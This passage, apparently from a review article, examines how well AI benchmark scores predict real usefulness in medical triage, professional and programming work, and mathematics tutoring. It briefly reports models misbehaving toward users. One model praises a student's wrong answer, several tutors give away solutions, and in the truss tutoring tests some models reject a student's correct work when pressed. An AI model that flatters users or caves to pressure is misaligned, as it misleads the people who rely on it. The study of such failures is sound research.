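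An earlier experiment by the same team found the opposite. On a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered answer, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have since withdrawn their general claim that natural conversation improves triage. Requiring a lettered answer can make a model look less safe in one case and safer in another, so no fixed correction will turn a benchmark result into an estimate of real use.

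Their reply doesn't disprove the criticism of ChatGPT Health, because they couldn't test the product itself and didn't run the 16 variations behind the headline figure. The asthma case without measurements also caused failures in every format, although the doctor who reviewed a sample of replies disagreed with the benchmark answer that this patient needed the emergency department.

Conditional advice is not necessarily safe either. It works only if the patient reads all of it and acts on the right part, and participants in Bean and colleagues' study often did not keep a correct suggestion. Both sides of the dispute sent the model a single message, so neither measured what patients would have done next. About 60% of the free-text replies made urgent care depend on further information, and 37% contained a question that nobody answered.

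### CARE-Bench

*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) has 500 cases adapted from medical conversations and consultations, and counts asking a question as a possible right answer. The model is given what the patient has disclosed so far and should do one of four things: ask for missing information, support self-care, recommend non-urgent care or recommend urgent care. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified the models' replies. One human reviewer agreed with 95% of its classifications in a sample, and another agreed with 85%.

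When the right step was to ask for more information, 11 models did so only 19% of the time. A brief instruction to be safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. When they didn't ask, the models most often recommended a non-urgent appointment too early. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a similar weakness in 1,000 simulated headache consultations. Models indicated that they couldn't yet decide in 5% of cases when the history was complete, and in only 14% when it was 20% complete.

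CARE-Bench's published results also allow a direct comparison of accuracy with complete and incomplete information. The public half of the test has 62 final rounds, in which the patient has disclosed everything, and 73 earlier ones. The accuracy figures below for earlier rounds are calculated from the published scores with the brief instruction in place.

| Model | Final rounds | Earlier rounds |
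|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 82% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 34% | 51% |

Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.5, and about −0.7 without the instruction, so models that did better with all the facts tended to do worse before they had them. This probably reflects how readily each model recommends a doctor more than how much medicine it knows. A model that nearly always recommends care will often be right once it has all the facts, but it will also often recommend care prematurely.

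With the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest overall score of the 11 models, above the larger Claude Opus 4.7. Hua and colleagues warn that the intervals overlap and the ranking isn't stable. They also limited replies to 300 tokens (about 225 words), which may have hurt models that put their recommendation at the end. Models that score well on this test are therefore not necessarily the best choice for a health service, but the results show that accuracy on complete cases is a poor predictor of whether a model will wait for the facts.

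Stronger models do seem better at asking for information when the task explicitly invites questions. In *PSEBench*, Han, Young and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether hospital incidents were reportable, and let them request missing facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88 out of 100 for recognising when facts were missing, GPT-5.5 scored 82, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 47. Although the task is very different from a patient's conversation with a chatbot, the results suggest that current models can notice missing facts but often don't ask about them unless prompted.

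### General models and specialised clinical tools

Benchmark strength carried over better when doctors asked the questions. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two tools built for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on MedQA, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate, and that the other two general models also beat both tools. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, the general models scored 77 to 88% and the clinical tools 61 to 63%.

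The team then collected 100 questions based on real physicians' queries. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that three doctors from a panel of 12 judged each answer without knowing which system had written it. They rated correctness, completeness, clarity and safety, and again preferred the general models, so the benchmarks had correctly predicted which kind of system doctors would rate more highly.

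OpenEvidence objected that the general models had probably seen the benchmark questions in training. That could inflate their MedQA lead but wouldn't explain the result on the physicians' questions. OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, but Oermann says the authors disclosed their relevant interests. UpToDate criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous standard for correct answers. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved, told Spichak that the ratings would favour general models because those models write more fluently. OpenEvidence came out ahead in a later preprint, but it helped collect the data and paid the doctors who rated the answers.

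Oermann and colleagues measured how doctors judged written answers, not whether patients recovered or doctors made better decisions. A physician has also usually examined the patient and selected the relevant facts, so a physician's query is much closer to an exam question than a patient's first message is. Benchmark scores are therefore more likely to predict a model's usefulness to physicians than to patients.

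## Professionals and programmers working with stronger and weaker models

Some experiments randomly assign workers models of different strength and measure how fast and how well they work. This is a more direct test of usefulness than doctors' ratings of written answers, which don't show whether a better model helps anyone get more work done. In experiments with translators, office professionals and programmers, people with stronger models generally finished sooner, but the quality of their work didn't always improve. The differences between models were also much smaller than you would expect from their benchmark scores.

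### Translators with 13 models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) hired 300 professional translators through two freelancing websites and randomly gave each of them one of 13 language models or no model. They translated business, academic and literary texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each person translated one text without help and then five more. Each of those five took about ten minutes without a model. Three experienced translators graded the results out of seven, and an average grade of six or more earned a $2 bonus on top of the $10 flat fee.

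People without a model took 601 seconds per text, while those with any of the 13 took 414, or 31% less. To see how much the choice of model mattered, Merali measured each model's strength by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it, and fitted a straight line:

y = a + b · log₁₀(compute)

Here y is the time or the grade, and b is how much y changes with each tenfold increase in compute. Ten times more compute cut the time by 12.3%, or about 50 seconds, and raised the grade by 0.25 points, or 0.18 standard deviations. The published test statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 20% for the time saved. Only about 20 people used each model, so the experiment can establish a trend across all 13 models but not which of two similar models is better.

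Merali also found that stronger models helped weaker translators more, though the proportional difference seems much smaller than the more than fourfold gap reported. Ten times more training compute reduced translation time by a reported 21.1% for the half who had been slower on the unaided text and 4.9% for the faster half, but both percentages seem to be shares of the average time for all translators. Merali's regression implies that with a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the slower half took about 580 seconds per text and the faster half about 230. As shares of each group's own time, the savings are about 15% and 10%.

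### Consultants, analysts and managers

A second paper by Merali, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), repeated the design a year later with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, analysing the results of a statistical test and evaluating supplier contracts. Participants earned $15 per task, and another $15 if an experienced colleague in the same field rated the work at least five out of seven.

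| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved per tenfold increase in compute | 12.3% | about 6%, not clearly different from zero |
| Time saved per year of model progress | – | 8% |
| Grade gained per tenfold increase in compute | 0.25 points | no visible gain on analytical tasks |

The 8% comes from a line with the model's release date as the predictor:

ln(time) = a + b · months

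where months counts from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Merali estimated b at −0.0069, and twelve months of that gives e^(−0.083) − 1, or about −8%. On a 25-minute task, that is two minutes. The estimate is imprecise, with an approximate 95% interval from almost nothing to 15%.

Merali also analysed people who had no model as if they had a model from month zero. Part of the 8% may therefore come from having a model at all rather than from having a newer one. Suppose people without a model take 25 minutes and people with any model take 20, regardless of its age. A line fitted through all of them would still slope downwards, because everyone at 20 minutes has a later date than most of those at 25.

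The estimate based on compute probably avoids this problem, since the logarithm of zero compute is undefined, but it could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.31). Merali attributes just over half of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better algorithms, but the compute estimate is too uncertain for that split to mean much. The translation experiment is much better evidence that a stronger model makes people faster.

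The gains also depended on the kind of work. Having any model raised people's total pay by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks but by only $0.34 on what Merali calls agentic tasks, such as building a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it. A year of model progress cut the time people took by 10.7% on analytical tasks and 4.8% on agentic ones, though the agentic figure isn't clearly different from zero.

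We can infer little about current agents from this. The participants had a text chatbot that couldn't open a spreadsheet or send an email, so they did those steps themselves, and a better model could speed up only the rest of the work. Merali acknowledges that the design may underestimate what models can do on such tasks.

### Better models, the same grades

Merali also had the models do the analytical tasks alone, and the same kind of expert graded the results. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the grade by about half a point, and the best models averaged more than six out of seven. People averaged 3.5 without a model and about 4.3 with one, whether the model was weak or strong.

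People improved on what a weak model could do alone, but when they used the strongest models, they handed in work that was one to two points worse than the model's own. Merali suggests that people aimed for a fixed standard and stopped there. However, their average grade of 4.3 was below the five that doubled their pay, so many would have earned more by submitting the strongest model's answer unchanged.

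Another possible explanation is that people described tasks to the models less completely than the tasks the models received when working alone. In ChatBench and the trial of medical advice, people often left out facts that the model needed. This would also help explain why translators' grades did rise with compute. A translator can paste in the source text, which contains nearly everything the model needs, while a consultant has to explain what the client wants, which figures matter and what the report is for.

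### Compute and release date instead of benchmark scores

Neither experiment used a benchmark score as the predictor. Models with more compute and later release dates tend to score higher, so using MMLU-Pro scores instead would probably have shown a trend in the same direction. But Merali's results can't show whether a model's score predicts people's speed better than its release date does.

The size of the slope matters more to a buyer. A year of progress can raise the best score on a benchmark by tens of points, but in Merali's second experiment it cut the time workers spent on a task by only 8%. Two models released three months apart would differ by about 2%, or 30 seconds on a 25-minute task. Few companies would notice that difference, even if the newer model scored much higher on a benchmark.

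In both experiments, whether people had a model made a much larger difference than which model they had. Among the consultants, analysts and managers, having any model raised base pay per minute by 81%.

### Programmers with seven models

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared programmers' results with models' scores on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions and a program tests them. The 243 programmers, 80% of them computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. The 17 tasks included solving algorithm problems from HumanEval, rearranging tables of data, and editing existing code.

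Participants had no model, a chat window, or autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code as the programmer types. The models were two sizes of Meta's CodeLlama (7 and 34 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, each in a chat and an autocomplete version, plus GPT-4o for chat only. The model received the task description only if the programmer typed it in.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no model | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating, out of 10 |
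|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | 60 seconds shorter | – | 6.9 |

People without a model took 400 seconds per task, and people with GPT-3.5 took about a fifth less time. GPT-3.5 was the only one of the four models with an effect clearly different from zero. The number of tasks people finished didn't differ significantly between any of the groups, perhaps because they had time for only three or four tasks in 35 minutes.

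The first three models ranked the same on how much they helped people as they did on HumanEval. GPT-4o scored highest on the benchmark but saved people slightly less time than GPT-3.5. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. The team also added the GPT-4o group later, after that model came out, so its members weren't randomly assigned along with everyone else.

Mozannar and colleagues stress that the gains weren't proportional to the scores. The chat version of CodeLlama 34B scores 19% higher on HumanEval than the 7B version, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scores 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster. They conclude that beyond some point, higher benchmark scores may not make a model more useful in practice.

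The data are too noisy to establish that. The 95% interval for the first gain runs from 2.8% to 38.7%, and for the second from −11.2% to 24.6%. If the true first gain was 2.8%, the same rate of return would predict a second gain of about 10%, close to the observed 8.3%. The experiment supports the weaker claim that a very large lead on HumanEval doesn't guarantee a large time saving.

The models were also least useful on algorithm problems, the kind HumanEval contains. Programmers who had a model spent 26.3% less time on data tasks and 17.1% less on editing tasks, but 11.4% more on algorithm problems. Mozannar and colleagues consider these figures only suggestive. They also chose the 17 tasks so that no model could solve all of them, which may have excluded the algorithm problems on which a model would have helped most. Still, a benchmark can rank models roughly correctly for a job even if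 its questions are a poor sample of that job.

### What users liked and what helped them

Companies that sell coding assistants can easily count how often users accept suggestions, but measuring how much time the suggestions save requires an experiment. In Mozannar and colleagues' data, acceptance rates would have been misleading. Programmers finished faster with CodeLlama 34B than with the 7B model, even though they accepted the larger model's suggestions less often and rated it less helpful. They also copied code from its chat replies slightly less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

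Users gave some reasons in their comments. Among people who used the autocomplete version of CodeLlama 34B, 54% complained that its suggestions ignored the context, compared with 32% for the 7B model. Some suggestions were in the wrong programming language. The chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two, and one user found it quicker to rely on memory. These faults didn't outweigh the help people got from the better suggestions.

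How long programmers kept suggestions was a better guide to time savings than how often they accepted them, because programmers often accept code just to look at it and then delete it. Over periods of up to a minute, suggestions from CodeLlama 34B and GPT-3.5 stayed in the code more often than those from the 7B model, which matches the order of the time savings.

People also rated the chat versions well above autocomplete, although they worked about equally fast with either. Ratings after a session may predict which product people will keep paying for. But in this experiment they were a worse measure of how much work people got done than the static benchmark was, at least for the two CodeLlama models.

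### Experienced developers on their own projects

Many of RealHumanEval's participants were students, and the tasks were short and new to them. By contrast, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. METR, the organisation behind the study, tests what AI systems can do. It paid the developers $150 an hour to do work that the projects needed anyway.

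The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. When allowed AI, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best coding models of early 2025, in the code editor Cursor.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate adjusts for that. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists and machine learning researchers had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

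The trial shows that a model can be among the best available on coding benchmarks and still slow down the people who use it. Becker and colleagues take this as some evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice. The trial didn't compare models, so it can't show whether a stronger one would have helped more.

Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting, and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the models' outputs, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. The developers knew their projects very well, and the models lacked much of the unwritten knowledge they had built up over the years. The slowdown was larger on the tasks that developers knew best.

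The work also had to meet a higher standard than on a typical benchmark. In early tests on some of the same projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their own often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke style rules. A benchmark that only runs the code could count such an attempt as a success, even though a developer would still have work to do before the project accepted it.

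Becker and colleagues caution against generalising from their result. They found no evidence against large time savings for people starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code, and they expected more reliable models to help even experts. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant adds that developers may have held back some important or daunting tasks from the trial because they feared having to do them without AI. If AI would have helped most on those tasks, the trial understated its benefit. The participant found it plausible that AI had slowed the work down in early 2025, but much less plausible that the models released a few months later would do so.

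### A later trial with better models

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

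The returning developers seem to have gone from a loss to a gain. The models had improved by then, but the developers had also had more practice, and both intervals for late 2025 include zero.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. If a developer has ten tasks and submits only the six that AI makes no difference to, the trial finds no benefit, even if AI would halve the time for the other four. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably also made developers choosier.

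Some participants also left tasks unfinished if they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, so they struggled to say how long either had taken. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates. Participants' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence of this, but the developers in the first trial had also been confident that AI was helping them.

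### Workers' estimates of their own gains

In METR (2026), a survey published in May, 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers estimated how much AI had changed their work. The median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question, and 3 times as fast.

AI may really increase speed more than value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on something so unimportant. A developer of AI tools could truthfully report a large gain in speed even though their employer gained much less.

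Both kinds of answer may also be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could see the public output of two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. Respondents weren't typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

A buyer running a trial should therefore measure the work itself. Staff who say a new model is twice as good may be right, but the developers in METR's study misjudged even whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down.

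### Hundreds of experiments together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. To put different kinds of result on one scale, they used

g = (average with AI − average for comparison) / standard deviation

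with a small correction for sample size. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, however, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a g of −0.35. ChatBench's GPT-4o users show the same pattern.

The same team had found similar values, 0.64 and −0.23, in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those experiments predate current language models and often used simple systems that sort cases into categories. The team's two analyses share almost no papers, so the pattern doesn't depend on one generation of AI.

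The team's loss compared with the better of people or the AI alone is partly a statistical effect. Suppose people and the AI both have a true accuracy of 70%, and chance moves each measured score by about 5 points. The higher of the two scores will then average almost 73%, so a team with a true accuracy of 70% will seem to have lost about 3 points. This effect can't account for large losses, but it makes the average loss look larger than it is.

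In the 2026 analysis, the best predictor of whether AI helped was whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. People gained a lot from an AI that was better than they were, and little or nothing from one that was worse. This supports the idea that a model's own ability carries over to its users, but a buyer also needs to know how skilled those users are, because the same model can help a novice and be useless to an expert.

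Several of the experiments fit this. METR's developers lost time using models that had far less information about their projects than the developers had. Slower translators gained more from stronger models than faster translators did. Merali's consultants and analysts are an exception, because their grades stayed the same even as the models outperformed them by more.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory, and chance can create a link between the AI's advantage over people and the gain people get from using it. Both are measured against people working alone, so if those people happen to do badly in an experiment, both are more likely to look large. The experiments also differ in many other ways. For example, the AI's advantage over people was concentrated in tasks that involve making a decision and was much smaller in tasks that involve creating something.

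Results were also better when people and the AI did different parts of the job. One reason may be that two workers can correct each other only if they make different mistakes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, express the chance that both are wrong as

P(both wrong) = hm + ρ √( h(1 − h) · m(1 − m) )

where h is the person's error rate, m is the model's, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Take a person who is right 80% of the time and a model that is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 2% of questions, so someone who could always tell which answer to trust would reach 98%. If the errors correlate at 0.5, both are wrong on 8%, and the most anyone could reach by choosing between them is 92%. The gain over the model alone shrinks from 8 points to 2.

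A benchmark average can't show this, because it doesn't measure whether the model fails on the same questions as the staff who will use it. A slightly weaker model could help them more if it fails on different questions than they do. The calculation covers only a choice between two finished answers, but in a conversation a person and a model may also reach an answer that neither would have found alone.

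### Skill at working with AI

How useful any model is depends partly on the user. Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at working with AI is distinct from skill at working alone, so the employee who is best at a job won't necessarily get the most out of a chatbot.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the model's replies to the same person changed when that person's messages took more account of the information the model had and needed. This suggests the skill is at least partly a habit that people could learn, which fits the Chinese trial in which short video lessons improved patients' conversations with a health chatbot.

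This variation between users can also make small trials of models misleading. If a company gives one model to five employees and another model to five others, the better communicators may happen to be in one group. Having every employee use both models on different tasks, in random order, removes most of that problem because it compares each person's results with one model to their own results with the other.

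## Solving mathematics problems and teaching them

A complete, correct answer from a chatbot usually saves an office worker time, but it may teach a student nothing, because the purpose of the exercise was to work it out. The ability to answer correctly, which most benchmarks measure, could therefore work against the user in tutoring. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) reported a trade-off between solving mathematics problems and teaching them. The trade-off appeared mainly in models that developers had specialised for one or the other, and later work suggests that it results from training rather than ability.

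### What MathTutorBench measures

The benchmark has seven tasks in three groups:

- subject expertise: solving word problems, and breaking a solution down into guiding questions
- understanding the student: judging whether a student's solution is right, finding the first wrong step, and reaching the right answer when the conversation already contains the student's wrong one
- pedagogy: writing the teacher's next reply, once with a short instruction to respond as an experienced and caring teacher, and once with a longer one that asks for guiding questions and small steps

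A program can mark the first two groups, but there are many good ways to reply to a student. Macina and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, a small language model that gives each reply a number for its teaching quality. It learned from about 8,100 pairs of replies, one better and one worse, by minimising

loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂ − m)

where r₁ is the score of the better reply, r₂ the score of the worse one, σ the S-shaped logistic function and m an optional margin. With m at zero, the loss is 0.69 if both replies get the same score, 0.05 if the better one is three points ahead and 3.05 if it is three points behind.

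The better replies typically asked a guiding question or probed the student's understanding, and many of the worse ones contained part of the solution. Macina and colleagues then tested the reward model on 482 replies by novice tutors that experts had rewritten. It scored the expert's version higher in 84% of cases. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B chose it less than 70% of the time when judging the same pairs.

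### One student's mistake

In one problem, 24 people will each have two sandwiches made with mini croissants, and 12 croissants cost $8. The student correctly calculates that they need 48 sandwiches, but then assumes that each sandwich needs two croissants and arrives at $64 instead of $32. The table shows how the reward model scored five replies.

| Reply from | What the reply does | Score |
|---|---|---|
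| GPT-4o mini, short instruction | Praises the student and confirms $64 | −4.25 |
| Human teacher | Says that four dozen are needed at $8 each, leaving only 8 × 4 to work out | −1.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, short instruction | Works out the 48 sandwiches again | −0.36 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro, long instruction | Asks why the student multiplied 24 by 2 | 7.47 |
| SocraticLM, long instruction | Confirms the 48 sandwiches, then asks how many croissants each one needs | 7.66 |

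Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, gives a reply typical of a solver. It starts calculating without mentioning the student's mistake. Other researchers trained the same model on tutoring conversations to make SocraticLM, which directs the student to the step that went wrong.

The measure also has two weaknesses. LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, scored almost as high as SocraticLM even though it asked about a step the student had got right. Qwen2.5-Math's unhelpful reply counts as a win because a model "wins" whenever its reply scores above the human teacher's. The reward model seems to detect the form of good teaching better than it detects whether a question addresses the student's mistake.

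### The reported trade-off

The next table gives the results for all eight models. The win rate is the share of replies that the reward model preferred to the human teacher's. The published table lists the OpenAI model as GPT-4o, but the technical details identify it as GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Problems solved | Right answer despite the student's wrong one | Win rate, short instruction | Win rate, long instruction |
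|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 74% | 64% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 19% | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 84% | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 49% | 6% | 7% |
| SocraticLM | 73% | 23% | 39% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 9% | 61% | 67% |
| ScienceTutor | 62% | 16% | 37% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 13% | 64% | 63% |

Macina and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between expertise and pedagogy, and that it depends on how far a developer has specialised a model for tutoring. The clearest evidence comes from two related models, SocraticLM and Qwen2.5-Math. SocraticLM's win rate is 33 points higher, but the share of problems it solves is 15 points lower.

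Across all eight models, however, the rank correlation between problems solved and win rate is about 0.2 with the short instruction and 0.5 with the long one. Eight models are too few to establish a positive relationship, but a general trade-off between solving and teaching would produce negative correlations. LearnLM solved the most problems and tied for the highest win rate with the short instruction. The two Llama 3.1 models differ by 21 points in solving but by only 2 or 3 in win rate. Solving ability is a poor predictor of teaching here, but these results don't show that it makes teaching worse.

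The middle column shows a different weakness. Llama 3.1 70B solved 91% of the problems when given only the problem, but reached the right answer in only 19% of cases when a student had already proposed a wrong one. GPT-4o mini, with nearly the same solving score, reached the right answer in 84% of those cases. A buyer who compared only the two models' solving scores would have missed this difference.

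### Size and specialisation

In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) introduced a second benchmark, KMP-Bench, which can be used to separate a model's size from its specialisation. It covers mathematics from kindergarten to eighth grade. They cut off 4,600 artificial tutoring conversations at a tutor's turn and had each model write the reply. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared each model's reply with the original on general criteria and on principles such as explanation, questioning and feedback. Human experts agreed with 90% of its judgements in a sample of 300 replies. The solving score in the table is for the last and hardest of three linked problems.

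| Model | Solving | Tutoring conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.0 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 82.2 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 76.1 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 83.2 | 30.8 |

In each pair, the larger model is better at both solving and tutoring. Specialising in mathematics raises the solving score by 1 to 5 points and is associated with a drop of 27 to 31 points in the tutoring score. If being better at solving problems made a model a worse tutor, the larger models should have scored lower on tutoring too. The mathematics versions may instead have become worse at conversation and following instructions in general.

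Training can also improve a model's tutoring. Shi, Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 150,000 tutoring conversations. It scored 37.0 in tutoring, 13 points more than Qwen2.5-Math 7B, and was slightly better at solving problems. Its tutoring score was still well below that of the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B, which had not been specifically trained to tutor.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Their tutor worked with a simulated student, and its reward for each conversation was

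r = s − λ(1 − a)

where s is how often the student solved the problem afterwards, a is 1 if other models approved of the teaching and 0 if they didn't, and λ is the penalty for bad teaching. With no penalty, the 7-billion-parameter tutor gave away the solution in 90% of conversations. In a stricter version, where a rejected conversation earned only the penalty, it did so in 5%, compared with 29% before training. Its MMLU score fell by less than a point and its score on competition mathematics by about two, so a buyer could hardly have detected the change from its benchmark scores.

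Among the untrained Qwen2.5 models in the same experiment, the 72-billion-parameter version gave away 61% of solutions, about twice as many as the 7-billion one. The smaller model probably solved fewer of the problems, so it had fewer answers to give away. Greater ability makes it easier for a model to give away answers, but its training determines whether it does.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, say both stages of training lead models to give answers rather than ask questions. Pretraining text is full of questions followed by answers, and post-training usually rewards replies that help immediately, so a question that helps only several turns later goes unrewarded. The researchers trained newer Qwen models as tutors and measured their win rates over human teachers on one of MathTutorBench's source datasets.

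| Model size (parameters) | Before training as a tutor | After |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 30% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 38% | 82% |
| 27 billion | 82% | 89% |

After this training, the smallest model performed nearly as well as the largest did without it. The largest model also came from a later generation of Qwen, so its strong initial performance may reflect better post-training as well as size.

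### Instructions to tutor

Most schools can't retrain a model, but they can give it instructions. In MathTutorBench, the longer instruction raised GPT-4o mini's win rate from 50% to 82% but barely changed Qwen2.5-Math's. An instruction can therefore remove much of the problem if the model can follow it. Telling the larger GPT-4o to act as a tutor wasn't enough in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' experiment, where it still gave away 35% of solutions.

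More recent models seem better at not revealing the answer. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), two light, inexpensive models had 450 conversations each. Claude Haiku 4.5 revealed the answer in 9% of its conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in 7%. The problems and simulated students differed from those in the 2025 experiment, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly.

Besides holding back the answer, a tutor has to recognise correct work. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that support bridges and roofs. Thirteen models first solved the problems, then saw a correct solution from a student who insisted it was wrong and demanded to know where the mistake was.

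| Model | Problems solved | Correct work confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the student's correct solution to a quarter of the problems it had solved itself. Across all 13 models, the published scores imply a rank correlation of 0.5 to 0.6, so solving ability predicts this skill to some extent but is a poor guide for choosing between strong models. A tutoring instruction might have helped, but Apostolakis and colleagues didn't give the models one. They also didn't test how often each model rejects correct work when the student asks neutrally, so some of the failures may not be a reaction to pressure.

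### Models and human tutors

*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared seven models with expert and novice tutors replying to the same student mistakes. Human annotators had rated 2,444 replies on whether they identified the mistake, located it, offered guidance and made clear what to do next. Larger models generally did better and came close to the experts on average. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, was about as far below average as the novices. Mistral 7B was an exception among the small models and did well on all four criteria.

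This seems to contradict MathTutorBench's conclusion because the two studies reward different things. None of the four criteria penalises giving away the answer, and finding a mistake takes mathematical ability. MathTutorBench's reward model learned to score questions above solutions, so it penalises a model that explains too much. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) also found that GPT-4o's feedback was too direct, and rated the much smaller Llama 3 8B higher for sound teaching.

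Quality ratings can also miss errors. In *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025), evaluators played students and asked five OpenAI models for help with 30 algebra problems, telling the models not to give the answer. Reviewers rated 90% of the conversations as high-quality tutoring, but found only 57% free of mathematical errors. The rated quality hardly differed between models, but on average 75% of GPT-4o's conversations were free of errors, compared with 47% of GPT-4's. GPT-4o had also solved more algebra problems on its own (97%, compared with 75% for GPT-4), so in this case the static score predicted a difference in tutoring accuracy that the quality ratings missed.

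### What students learn

A tutor's reply can follow every rule of good teaching and still not help. *DICE* (Pal, Ji and Srihari, 2026) describes a student who correctly answers $270 to a problem about printing costs. The tutor, SocraticLM, suggests that the student has forgotten the tax, and the student changes the answer to $250. The tutor keeps asking questions until the student returns to $270. Pal and colleagues also used simulated students to compare each recommended intervention with letting the student carry on alone. Nearly half of the interventions did not help or did harm.

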